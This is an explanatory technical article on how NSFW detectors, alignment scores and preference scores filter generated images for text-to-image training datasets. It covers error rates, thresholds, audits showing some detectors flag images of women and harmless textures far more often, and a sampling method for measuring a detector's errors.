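# Filtering generated images with NSFW detectors and preference scores: error rates, thresholds and skewed datasets

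## How filters decide which generated images enter a dataset

A text-to-image model, or image generator, turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Training one takes millions of pictures with matching text, and developers often use existing generators to make some of these pictures, partly because of cost. According to *Fine-T2I* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a high-quality photograph often costs ten dollars or more and typically comes with a licence that forbids passing it on.

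Generators also produce images that are unsuitable for training, such as unrequested nudity, a hand with six fingers, or four dogs when the prompt specified three. Developers therefore use software to filter the images before they enter the dataset. An NSFW ("not safe for work") detector gives each image a score or label for unsuitable content, mostly nudity and sex, sometimes violence. An alignment score measures how well an image matches its text. A preference score, such as PickScore, comes from a model trained to predict which of two images people prefer for a prompt. For each score, the developer chooses a threshold, the value at which the filter switches from keeping an image to removing it.

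These filters make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. If a detector removes many harmless beach scenes, the finished dataset has fewer of them than its makers planned. This unintended change in the dataset's make-up is called skew.

### From prompt to training set

Ma and colleagues describe the whole process of building Fine-T2I, an open dataset of about six million image-text pairs, and give counts for most steps. They had a language model write prompts from a weighted list of categories and styles, then cleaned the prompts before generating any images.

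| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Language model writes prompts | 44,800,567 prompts |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 5,555,147 prompts |
| Safety check on the prompts | 5,497,062 prompts |
| Check that each prompt fits its category and style | 5,158,969 prompts |
| Image generation, then image filters | 6,145,693 image-text pairs |

The last row is larger than the one above it because each prompt led to four pairs. A second model wrote a longer version of every prompt, and both the original and the longer version went to the generators twice, once for a square picture and once for a random format. That makes roughly 20.6 million pairs before the image filters, which removed about 70% of them.

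In Ma and colleagues' pipeline, the generators made one to three candidates for each picture. The pipeline kept the candidate with the highest aesthetic score, which rates how attractive an image looks without considering its prompt, and discarded it unless it scored above 5.5. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, then compared each remaining picture with its prompt using a written checklist and rejected any picture with even one defect. Ma and colleagues used this slow check because the preference scores they considered, HPSv2 and HPSv3, often missed small mismatches and common generation faults.

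Their safety check worked on prompts. Many other pipelines run an NSFW detector on the images, since a harmless prompt can still produce an unsuitable picture, though this seems to happen rarely. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 harmless prompts to each of seven generators they had trained. Their detector flagged between 0.5% and 1.5% of the resulting images, which they regard as detector noise. It flagged 18% or more when the prompts were written to provoke unsafe images.

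What survives becomes training data. From that point the new model learns from the kept images alone.

### Why software does the looking

One person could check every image in a small pool, but a large dataset would take decades. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, report that content moderators, who review material for online platforms, often have 10 to 30 seconds to decide. At that speed, one reviewer working 1,800 hours a year would need 280 to 830 hours for 100,000 images and 32 to 95 years for the 20.6 million pairs of Fine-T2I.

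The other reason is that the work can distress the people who do it. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Of these, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw distressing material daily had more distress and more secondary trauma than those who saw it less often. A survey at a single point in time cannot prove that the images caused the distress. A third of the moderators also reported exposure to child sexual abuse material, which is worse than what most pools of generated images contain. Still, researchers who look through datasets report similar effects on a smaller scale. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) describes nausea and headaches from examining LAION-400M, a collection of some 414 million image-text pairs from the web. *When Testing AI Tests Us* extends the concern to red-teamers,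 who repeatedly provoke generative models into harmful output and document it.

Automation reduces this exposure but does not eliminate it, because people still have to label a sample of images by hand to measure a detector's error rate.

### CLIP vectors and cosine similarity

Many NSFW detectors and most alignment scores are built on CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that one can picture as an arrow. From 400 million image-text pairs, CLIP learned to point the arrows of an image and its own caption in similar directions, and the arrows of mismatched pairs in different ones.

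Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree in direction, whatever their length. For vectors *a* and *b* it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides that sum by the product of their lengths as arrows. For the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Arrows in the same direction score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and opposite arrows score −1.

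Cosine similarities between real CLIP vectors cover only a narrow part of the possible range. A picture and a perfectly good caption often score near 0.3, so a small difference can determine whether a filter keeps the pair. LAION-400M excludes every pair that scored below 0.3. Birhane and colleagues tried that rule on a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption that called it a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. The filter would have removed the accurate caption and kept the other. The example shows that cosine similarity measures associations CLIP learned from the web, not accuracy, but they chose it to make a point, and it doesn't show how often this happens.

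An alignment score such as the CLIP score compares the image's vector with the vector of its prompt. A CLIP-based NSFW detector either compares the image's vector with vectors for unsafe concepts or passes it to a small classifier, without using the prompt. Because both filters use CLIP's image vector, a wrong association inside CLIP can affect both, and adding the second filter does not necessarily correct the first filter's errors.

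### Filters that recent image models report

*HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), by Cai, Chen, Gao and colleagues at the company HiDream.ai, has a fairly typical list. Most of its training images come from the web and from licensed collections, with some synthetic before-and-after pairs for image editing, but the filters are the ones that people also apply to generated images. After removing near-duplicates, about 20% of the pool, the team applied:

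- an NSFW detector, the CLIP-based one published by LAION, the non-profit behind LAION-400M;
- an aesthetic score, also from LAION;
- a watermark detector;
- a vision-language model, for editing pairs and for sets of pictures that should show the same person or object;
- two technical checks, one a learned quality score and the other a count of bytes per pixel after saving the image as a JPEG.

The byte-count filter removes blurred and heavily compressed pictures, and it may also remove flat, minimalist drawings, which compress to very few bytes. The report gives no threshold or removal count for any filter on this list, so outsiders can't work out what the filters did to the data. *HiDream-I1* (2025), which describes the company's previous model, also omits these figures and lists nearly the same filters, including the same LAION tools for nudity, aesthetics and watermarks.

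Other teams publish more detail about their filters. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) combines NSFW exclusion with filters for quality, aesthetics and text-image alignment, and tightens them as training moves to higher resolutions, raising the aesthetic threshold from 3.0 to 4.6. It reports that about 34% of images pass the image-quality filter at one stage and 20% at the next. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a pool of 600 million images after safety and quality filtering, with an in-house aesthetic score modelled on pairwise preferences. The score also helps set the proportions of a training mix, which is less strict than removing every image below a threshold.

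The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), from MOSI.AI, argues against most of this filtering. It recommends keeping images with flaws such as watermarks and blurry faces and describing the flaws in the captions. The team still removed duplicates and AI-generated images, which shrank the corpus from about five billion images to three billion, and one of its sources had been checked for NSFW content before the team received it.

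The effect of a similarity threshold depends on the scores it is applied to. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) drops pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.20, measured with a multilingual version of CLIP. Many tools multiply the cosine by 100, and on that scale *SD-MAR* (2026) set a threshold of 15 for its generated pairs. This removed 6 of 2,074 pairs in one category and none of the 3,927 in the other two. *BlendFusion* (Venkatesh and Velury, 2026) used a threshold of 20 for its own images. That threshold would probably have removed a large part of the first *SD-MAR* category, where the average score was about 21.

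### A pool of 100,000 images

Suppose a team has generated 100,000 images, of which 2,000 are unsuitable. The base rate, the share of unsuitable images before filtering, is 2%. Suppose also that the NSFW detector, at the chosen threshold, flags 90% of the unsuitable images and 5% of the suitable ones. These detector percentages are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged and removed | Kept | Total |
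|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Suitable | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

The 4,900 suitable images that the detector flags are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of all 98,000 suitable images, or 5%. The 200 unsuitable images that the detector lets through are false negatives. Recall is the share of unsuitable images that the detector flags, which is 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsuitable, which is 1,800 of 6,700, or 27%.

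When suitable images outnumber unsuitable ones by 49 to 1, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate removes more suitable images than unsuitable ones. Out of 1,000 images, it would remove about 18 of the 20 unsuitable ones and 49 of the 980 suitable ones.

Retention rate is the share of a group of images that passes the filter. In this pool, it is 93.3% overall and 95% for the suitable images. It can also be calculated for filters that use an alignment or preference score, and for any group of images, such as portraits, night scenes or watercolours.

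The figure of 2,000 is a round number in a realistic range. Friedrich and colleagues ran four detectors over the same 7.94 million generated images from three public datasets, and the detectors flagged 1.21%, 1.72%, 2.43% and 12.76% of them. Their rates differ partly because their policies differ. On real photographs from the web dataset MONET, the rates of the same four detectors ranged only from 0.94% to 3.38%. All of these are flag rates, not base rates. The detector in the example flags 6.7% of a pool in which 2% is unsuitable, so a team that took its flag rate for the base rate would overestimate the base rate by a factor of more than three.

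### Why skew goes unnoticed

The 4,900 false positives would do little damage if they were a random sample of the suitable images. But suppose 3,000 of the suitable images show people in swimwear and the detector wrongly flags half of them. The counts in the table above would stay the same, but the filter would keep only 50% of the swimwear images, compared with 96.4% of the other suitable images.

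The kept set doesn't look any different either. It contains 200 unsuitable pictures among 93,300, about one in 470, so someone who opens 100 at random has roughly an 80% chance of seeing none. No single picture shows that swimwear images are missing. To find the gap, someone has to look at the removed images or compare proportions before and after filtering, and teams have little reason to open a folder of images that a detector has marked as pornographic. Using several filters in sequence makes the gap harder to find, because the second filter usually never scores the images that the first one removed.

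When people do publish retention rates, the rates can differ a great deal. Venkatesh and Velury rendered pictures from eight three-dimensional scenes, without a diffusion model, and filtered out those that were too dark or lacked detail or recognisable content. The filters kept 5.2% of the pictures from a barbershop and 53.4% of those from a city square. As a result, the barbershop's share fell from 31% of all renders to 7% of the filtered set, while the square's rose from 16% to 39%. Most of the barbershop pictures may really have been useless. A team can't determine that from the retention rate alone, but can use it to decide which pictures to check.

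The same arithmetic matters more for pictures of people. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of CLIP filtering on a large web dataset, found that the filter was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ identity and non-Western regions, and that it widened existing gaps. It also found that many images from sexually explicit websites remained after both NSFW and CLIP filtering.

Some teams check whether filtering skews their dataset. *PoseDreamer* (2026), a pipeline that generates pictures of people in known body poses, removes images in which the pose came out wrong. This filter kept 77.7% of the images from one source of poses and 60.1% of those from another, which consisted of yoga poses that the generator had not learned. The team compared the distribution of poses before and after filtering and found that it had barely changed. They could do this because they still had the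 poses of the rejected images. A team that deletes its rejected images, along with their prompts and scores, cannot make this comparison later.

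## How NSFW image detectors work and what they mistake

An NSFW detector gives an image one or a few scores, and its mistakes depend a good deal on how it computes them. Dataset makers often name their detector even if they publish nothing else about their filtering, so a reader who knows the main types can make a fair guess about which harmless images the filter may have removed.

### Networks trained on scraped images

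A convolutional neural network slides many small grids of weights across an image. In the first layers, each grid responds to a simple local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour, and later layers combine these responses to detect shapes and objects. Training adjusts the weights to match the output to the example images' labels as closely as possible.

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, describe a well-known detector of this type. It uses a standard network, InceptionV3, to give each image five scores between 0 and 1: porn, hentai (sexual drawings in the style of Japanese comics), sexy, neutral and drawings. The training images came from a program that scrapes NSFW images from the web, and nobody has published how many there were. The makers of RedCaps, a large dataset of image-text pairs, filtered their images with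 this network. Researchers still use this old design. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) applies a 2018 detector of this type to generated pictures of women and men, with the caveat that such detectors tend to flag more images of women.

### Detectors built on CLIP vectors

Other detectors start from the image vector that CLIP has already produced.

LAION's detector passes CLIP's 768-number image vector through a small three-layer network, which outputs a score from 0 to 1. LAION trained it on about 242,000 images from LAION-5B, its web dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, and did not explain how it chose them. The network is only about 20 megabytes, so a team that has already computed CLIP vectors for another filter can get an NSFW score with almost no extra computation, which has helped make the detector a standard component. NVIDIA's data-curation software includes LAION's network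 in its *NSFW Filter* module, with a default threshold of 0.5, and NVIDIA advises users to review a sample of scores before settling on a value.

The safety checker in Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022, needs no training beyond CLIP's own. Its developers turned a list of unsafe concepts into CLIP text vectors and published the vectors without the words. For an image vector *v* and concept vectors *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the checker flags the image if

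cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ) > *t*

for at least one concept, where *t* is the threshold. It then replaces the image with a black one. Leu and colleagues count 17 concepts, while Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, count 20, including "nude", "sex" and "porn". A single match is enough to remove a picture, so every concept on the list gives a harmless picture another chance to exceed the threshold. There is also no list of harmless concepts to weigh against it. A picture that resembles "porn" slightly and "fruit bowl" strongly gets no credit for the fruit bowl.

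Q16, another CLIP-based detector, compares each image with two learned vectors, one for morally acceptable images and one for unacceptable images, and assigns it to the closer one. It targets violence and other disturbing content but not sex, so researchers often run it alongside a nudity detector.

### Vision transformers and body-part detectors

Many newer detectors are vision transformers, which cut the image into small squares, turn each square into a vector and repeatedly update every vector with information from the others. Developers usually take one already trained on a large general image collection and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, on NSFW examples.

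Falconsai's detector, a popular free model, is one of these. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made nude images on the forum 4chan, the detector was trained on about 80,000 proprietary images and has two labels, "nsfw" and "normal".

The detector from the stock-image company Freepik sorts images into four levels: neutral, low, medium and high. A team can remove only the top level for a general dataset, or the top two for a children's product, without searching for a numerical threshold. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that the detector was trained on 100,000 synthetically labelled images. Presumably software assigned those labels, so the detector may have learned the software's mistakes. Freepik lists the model at 86.4 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

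Unlike all of these, NudeNet is an object detector. It covers only nudity, drawing boxes around exposed body parts and naming them. A team can decide which parts count as unsuitable, and anyone who checks the output can see what triggered a flag.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can also work as an NSFW detector if the user gives it an image and an instruction such as "classify the image as safe or unsafe". The policy is in the instruction, so the user can change the policy by editing the instruction, without building a new training set.

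The wording of the instruction affects the result. Qu and colleagues tried three instructions with GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of 2023. The one that didn't define unsafe content scored 0.61 on their overall measure, while the two that did scored 0.68 and 0.71. Their final results used a majority vote across all three. They also had to train a separate language model to sort the free-text answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain, and they counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe".

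Speed and price were the main objections at the time. Qu and colleagues spent about 50 minutes and $20 classifying 1,000 images. At that rate, a pool of 100,000 would take three and a half days and cost $2,000. Cheaper models have since made the approach practical for datasets of moderate size. Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, had GPT-4o-mini label 76,400 generated images, with a yes or no for each of seven categories. A separate moderation model scored the same images. Where the two disagreed, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the moderation result in words and asked it to reconsider. They then checked about 10% of the images by hand, mostly the disputed ones, and found high agreement with the final labels.

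Their data also show that the same prompt often produced both safe and unsafe images. They generated ten images for each of 7,640 prompts, most of which described unsafe scenes. About 54% of the images were unsafe, but 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image.

Liu and colleagues used these labels to train a detector that works inside the generator. It scores the partly formed image after 10 of the usual 50 or so steps and stops generation if the score is too high. This saves computing time, but it leaves no rejected image to inspect unless the team records the prompt and random seed and generates the picture again.

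### An audit with safe photographs

The most detailed evidence on false positives comes from Leu and colleagues' audit of three detectors: the InceptionV3 network, LAION's CLIP classifier and Stable Diffusion's checker. For the first two, they counted an image as flagged if its porn score or NSFW score exceeded 0.7. All the test images were supposed to be safe, so every flag counted as a false positive and the team never had to collect or view pornography.

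The pictures of people came from two public datasets. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) was collected automatically from the web, and MSCOCO consists mostly of everyday scenes. Earlier researchers had labelled the people in parts of both by perceived gender and skin tone, and in GCC also by age. Leu and colleagues kept only images in which everyone had the same label. For gender, this left 4,037 images of women and 7,069 of men in GCC, and 3,611 of women and 8,017 of men in MSCOCO. As a control, they used 11,685 images from PASS, a dataset without people.

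| Share of safe images flagged | PASS (no people) | GCC | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 network | 0.09% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| LAION's CLIP classifier | 0.009% | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 1.1% | 4.7% | 1.2% |

The audit reports a control rate of 0.397% for the InceptionV3 network, but its count of 10 flagged images out of 11,685 gives 0.09%. The network seems to flag images of people in MSCOCO about as often as landscapes if the reported rate is right, but about five times as often if the count is right.

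LAION's classifier flagged 1 of 11,685 pictures without people and 834 of 11,106 pictures of people in GCC. A team that tested it only on landscapes and buildings would conclude that it hardly ever makes a mistake. Nobody selected the GCC images by hand, so some may have been borderline, but that can't explain the differences between groups of people.

| Share of safe images flagged | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
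|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 network, GCC | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.73% | 0.10% |
| InceptionV3 network, MSCOCO | 0.83% | 0.24% | 0.49% | 0.22% |
| LAION's classifier, GCC | 18.53% | 0.66% | 8.35% | 1.91% |
| LAION's classifier, MSCOCO | 5.12% | 0.80% | 2.35% | 1.18% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker, GCC | 5.55% | 4.11% | 5.19% | 1.62% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker, MSCOCO | 1.25% | 1.24% | 1.59% | 0.74% |

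In the GCC dataset, LAION's classifier flagged images of women 28 times as often as images of men, so filtering with it lowers the share of women in the images that remain. Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing something ordinary, such as playing a sport, eating or posing for the camera. Among the few flagged men, many had features people associate with femininity.

Stable Diffusion's checker had a much smaller gap, and almost none on MSCOCO. It uses the same type of CLIP image encoder as LAION's classifier, so the large gap probably comes from the small network that LAION trained on top, perhaps because most of the unsafe images in its training set showed women. We can't tell from the audit, because LAION has not described how it selected those images.

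The skin-tone figures are weaker evidence. All three detectors flagged lighter-skinned people more often, but the darker-skinned group in GCC has only 1,048 images, so the 0.10% rate in the first row represents a single image. The audit also does not separate skin tone from gender, so part of the difference could arise because the two groups have different shares of women. Leu and colleagues ask readers to treat this result with caution.

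For age, only GCC has labels.

| Share of safe GCC images flagged | 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 745 | 2,535 | 2,980 | 223 |
| InceptionV3 network | 1.07% | 0.91% | 0.37% | 0% |
| LAION's classifier | 1.21% | 12.31% | 3.52% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 9.13% | 6.79% | 3.99% | 5.83% |

The InceptionV3 network and Stable Diffusion's checker flag pictures of children at the highest rate, while LAION's classifier flags pictures of people aged 15 to 29 most often. The audit's text swaps the two CLIP-based detectors in describing these results. Its conclusion that children rank first or second with every detector also contradicts the table, where they rank third of four with LAION's classifier. Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies in nappies or without clothes.

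All these rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.7 to NVIDIA's default of 0.5 would make LAION's classifier also flag every image that scores in between, so its false positive rates on the same photographs would be at least as high as those in the tables.

The audit has no unsafe images, so it says nothing about recall. A detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect result.

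### Faces, hands and doughnuts

Leu and colleagues also made heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image by how much they influenced the score. For the InceptionV3 network they used Grad-CAM, which works from the network's internal responses. For the two CLIP-based detectors they used RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of the image and records how the score changes. An area is important if hiding it consistently lowers the score.

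The pictures that the InceptionV3 network wrongly flagged included hands, women's faces and people eating. It isn't clear whether the open mouth or just the close view of a face triggered the flag in the eating pictures. Bare skin seemed to raise the score too.

Almost every heatmap for LAION's classifier centred on a face. In one picture, a woman stood beside a man who was wearing much less, and the heatmap still centred on her face. This fits the gender gap in the table and suggests that the classifier could flag a generated portrait of a fully dressed woman.

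Stable Diffusion's checker reacted to some women's faces and to sausages, bananas and doughnuts, especially the hole in the doughnut. When someone in the picture was eating, the map highlighted the food instead of the mouth. The other two detectors flagged none of the pictures that showed only food. Stable Diffusion's checker measures how closely an image resembles a list of hidden concepts. Leu and colleagues suspect that some of these concepts describe shapes similar to the foods, which the checker could easily confuse.

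A heatmap shows which part of a picture raised the score but not why, and the published maps are a small selection. They are more useful for choosing which groups of images to test than for estimating how often an error occurs.

### When the filter flags wallpaper

The audit used photographs. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker has made much larger errors on generated images that show no people or objects at all.

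In *On Synthetic Texture Datasets*, Hoak and McDaniel (2024) set out to generate a large set of texture images for studying what image classifiers learn. They combined 56 texture words, such as "striped", "scaly" and "paisley", with words for colour, style and arrangement to make 96,768 prompts, such as "photorealistic randomized vivid red polka-dotted texture". They ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion, whose safety checker flagged up to 60% of the initial images.

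To find out why, they switched off the blacking-out and looked at the flagged images. None had explicit content. They tended to be smoother and more muted in colour than the others, but nothing in them explained the decision. The words that led to the most flags were mostly texture names, so careful wording of the prompts could not have solved the problem.

"Paisley" was the worst word, and nearly every prompt containing it produced at least one flagged image out of five. The checker could produce this result by flagging only 60% of paisley images. If it flagged them independently of one another, the chance that all five would pass is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so about 99% of the prompts would have at least one flag.

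Hoak and McDaniel needed five images for every prompt, so they generated new ones until five had passed the NSFW detector. At a flag rate of 60%, that takes 12.5 attempts on average. This produced 483,840 images, which later filters for texture quality and prompt match reduced to 246,285. Before those later filters, counting the images per prompt or per texture would not reveal how many the detector had rejected.

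The checker had still changed the dataset by determining which five paisley images got in. The flagged images were smoother and more muted, so the accepted ones are probably rougher and more vivid than the generator's usual output. Regeneration moves the skew from the number of images in each group to the kind of image within each group, where it is harder to find. It is known in this case only because Hoak and McDaniel recorded and published the flags. They excluded the flagged images from the release on ethical grounds, although they had found nothing explicit, so other researchers cannot compare them with the accepted ones.

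In *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, Stöckl (2022) generated ten images for each of 26,204 nouns from the dictionary database WordNet, using each noun's definition as the prompt. The safety checker turned 4,620 of the 262,040 images black, or 1.76%. Stöckl did not replace them, so the folders still show which nouns lost images. "System clock" was one, clearly by mistake. The checker also missed some sexual images generated for a vulgar noun. Stöckl did not count how many of the black images had been harmless, so 1.76% is the share of images flagged, not the checker's error rate.

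An overall rate this low is compatible with Hoak and McDaniel's 60% rate for textures, because if textures made up 1% of a pool, they would add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate.

### Benchmarks with real and generated images

Newer comparisons do include unsafe images, and most of them report the F1 score. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, and it is high only if both are high. It also depends on the share of unsafe images in the test. The invented detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.41 in a pool where 2% of the images are unsafe, and 0.92 in a test where half of them are. Benchmarks usually resemble the second case, so a detector usually scores higher on them than it would on an ordinary pool.

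UnsafeBench is the main public test that separates real from generated images. Qu and colleagues searched LAION-5B and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, for 158 unsafe keywords and labelled the results by hand. After they dropped images that nobody could classify, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were unsafe. These are some of the F1 scores for sexual content:

| Detector | Real images | Generated images |
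|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's CLIP classifier | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| LLaVA, an open vision-language model | 0.674 | 0.866 |

The first three detectors score 5 to 11 points lower on generated images, while MultiHeaded, a CLIP-based classifier trained only on generated images, scores 12 points higher. This suggests that training data are a large part of the problem, and that a detector trained on some generated images is a better choice for filtering them.

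Qu and colleagues grouped the errors and found that detectors often missed unsafe content in images with an artistic style or a grid of several small pictures, both of which were common in generated images. To test this, they took real unsafe photographs that the detectors had caught, used Stable Diffusion to give them an oil-painting style of increasing strength, and also cut them into grids. After they removed altered pictures whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variants remained. The detectors generally caught fewer images as the style grew stronger or the grid finer. The sample is small, but the experiment changes one thing at a time, unlike a comparison of two collections.

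People disagree about these images too, with only moderate agreement among the three labellers (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Qu and colleagues note that it is an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe in a painting. Inconsistent labels limit how well a detector can score.

In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) ran more recent detectors on 1,054 images from the sexual category of UnsafeBench, 683 unsafe and 371 safe. Two of the detectors, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, are vision-language models fine-tuned for image safety. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

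| Detector | Recall | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Falconsai | 41% | 7% |
| Freepik | 76% | 21% |
| LlavaGuard | 83% | 25% |
| Adam-ViT, a vision transformer | 68% | 29% |
| NudeNet | 78% | 51% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 94% | about 90% |

The safe images in this test are unusually hard because they came from searches for sexual keywords. On 11,685 pictures without people, again from PASS, every detector was right about 99% of the time. The rates in the table are therefore closer to what a team should expect for swimwear, underwear and close embraces than for a mixed pool.

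Freepik's detector has the best balance among the small ones. Falconsai's wrongly removes few images but misses 59% of the unsafe ones, and ShieldGemma 2 flags nearly everything in this test. Panchal and colleagues work for a company that sells a rival detector, which had the highest F1 and 89% recall, though its image-only stage flagged 36% of the safe images. Results also depend on settings. ShieldGemma 2's developers reported an F1 of 0.64 on the same category, while Panchal and colleagues measured 0.77.

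The models also differ greatly in speed. Processing one image at a time on one graphics card, Falconsai's detector took 7 milliseconds per image and LlavaGuard took 4.1 seconds. At those speeds, 100,000 images would take Falconsai's detector about 12 minutes and LlavaGuard almost five days.

The older tools also do badly on generated images in other tests. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three detectors with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's checker matched the human labels on 59.0% of them, a classifier from the earlier Unsafe Diffusion project on 73.5%, and a commercial moderation service on 89.2%. Part of the gap may exist because Stable Diffusion's checker targets sexual content and does not cover violence.

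A newer model is not always better outside the category it handles well. *SingGuard* (2026) tests safety models on images without text and reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision has an F1 of 0.83 for pornography, 0.19 for violence and 0.0025 for weapons. Using this model to remove images of weapons would be about the same as having no filter.

### Faults that newer detectors share

Art still causes errors in both directions. The detectors in UnsafeBench missed nudity in a painted style, while others remove harmless art. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large web dataset, used three NSFW detectors together. Many of the images that one of them rejected were only mildly unsafe or even safe, with nudity that typically appeared in sculptures and paintings. Another, probably Falconsai's, also removed many pictures that were not clearly unsafe. Falconsai's detector wrongly flagged the fewest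 images in the comparison by Panchal and colleagues, but 65% of their test images were unsafe, far more than in an ordinary dataset.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared four detectors with human labels on 8,015 generated images. Three experts labelled each image for nudity, violence and horror, and the majority label was used for the comparison. The team chose a detector that puts written questions to a vision-language model, because it was accurate and easy to adapt, and judged plain CLIP similarity too inaccurate. The remaining disagreements between people and software came from different levels of tolerance, abstract or artistic content, and badly generated images.

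It is not known whether the newer detectors still flag women more often, because none of these benchmarks reports false positives separately for women and men. Panchal and colleagues list such an analysis as future work. *Bias at the End of the Score* measures exposure as the area of bare body skin divided by the total area of body skin, face, clothes and hair. The numerator excludes the face so that portraits do not count as exposed. Researchers could use this ratio to compare detector results for women and men who show equal amounts of skin. If a detector still flagged the women more often, their clothing could not explain the difference.

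No one has repeated the texture test with the newer models. Their good results on PASS are weak evidence that they would classify textures like paisley wallpaper correctly, because PASS consists of ordinary photographs, which are not much like them.

Many datasets are still filtered with older detectors. The current code of NVIDIA's curation software, for example, downloads LAION's CLIP classifier, which flagged 18.5% of the safe images of women in GCC.

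## Measuring a detector's error rates on your own images

Benchmarks help a team choose a detector, but its error rates on the team's own images can be very different from its benchmark results. To measure those error rates, people have to label a sample of the team's images. Content moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds per decision, and at that pace one person can label 2,500 images in 7 to 21 hours.

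### What a 1% error rate does to 100,000 images

In the same pool of 100,000 images with 2,000 unsuitable ones, a more cautious detector with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1% correctly removes 1,400 images and wrongly removes 980. Its precision is 59%, so about two in five removals are mistakes. The other 600 unsuitable images stay in the dataset.

Precision changes with the base rate even if the detector performs exactly as before:

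| Base rate | Correct removals per 100,000 images | Wrong removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 7,000 | 900 | 89% |
| 2% | 1,400 | 980 | 59% |
| 0.5% | 350 | 995 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 70 | 999 | 7% |

Wrong removals hardly change across the last three rows because nearly all the images in each row are suitable. Correct removals fall with the base rate.

### Write the definition first

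Before anyone labels an image, the team should write down what counts as unsuitable. The definition should cover the borderline cases that labellers will see, such as swimwear, breastfeeding, statues, painted nudes and blood in medical pictures. Otherwise the measured error rates will mix the detector's mistakes with differences over what counts as unsuitable.

These differences can be large. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts an image as harmful if it helps someone do harm, even if nothing in it looks offensive, such as a forged record or a diagram of a dangerous procedure. On 500 such images, LlavaGuard had a recall of 1.6% and ShieldGemma 2 had 5.6%, while the best of the five dedicated detectors tested reached 44%. In the test by Panchal and colleagues, detectors named LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 caught 83% and 94% of the unsafe sexual images.

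A more explicit definition helped GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, catch more of the images. It caught 62.6% when it judged them by a general safety policy and 90.8% when it checked three written conditions and an exception for each type of harm. Human labellers would probably also benefit from a checklist like this, though the experiment did not test that.

Labellers also need a way to mark images they can't judge. Qu and colleagues used the label "not applicable" for images that were too blurry or had unreadable text. They gave it to 13% of the real images and 29% of the generated ones, and left these images out of their benchmark. A team filtering a dataset has to keep or remove such images, so its definition should include a rule for them.

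### Sampling, labelling and weighting

The measurement has five steps:

1. Run the detector on the whole pool and count the flagged and unflagged images.
2. Draw a random sample from each of these two groups.
3. Mix the samples, hide the scores, and have two people label every image independently. A third person decides where they disagree.
4. Scale the counts in each sample up to the size of its group.
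5. Calculate the error rates from the scaled counts, with an interval for each.

Hiding the scores matters because a labeller who knows that the detector flagged an image may look harder for something wrong with it.

For step 4, let *F* and *U* be the numbers of flagged and unflagged images in the pool, *f* and *u* the numbers labelled from each group, and *h* and *m* the numbers of unsuitable images found in the two samples. The estimated numbers of unsuitable images that the detector caught and missed in the whole pool are

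*H* = *F* × *h* / *f* and *M* = *U* × *m* / *u*

The rates follow from these:

- precision = *h* / *f*
- recall = *H* / (*H* + *M*)
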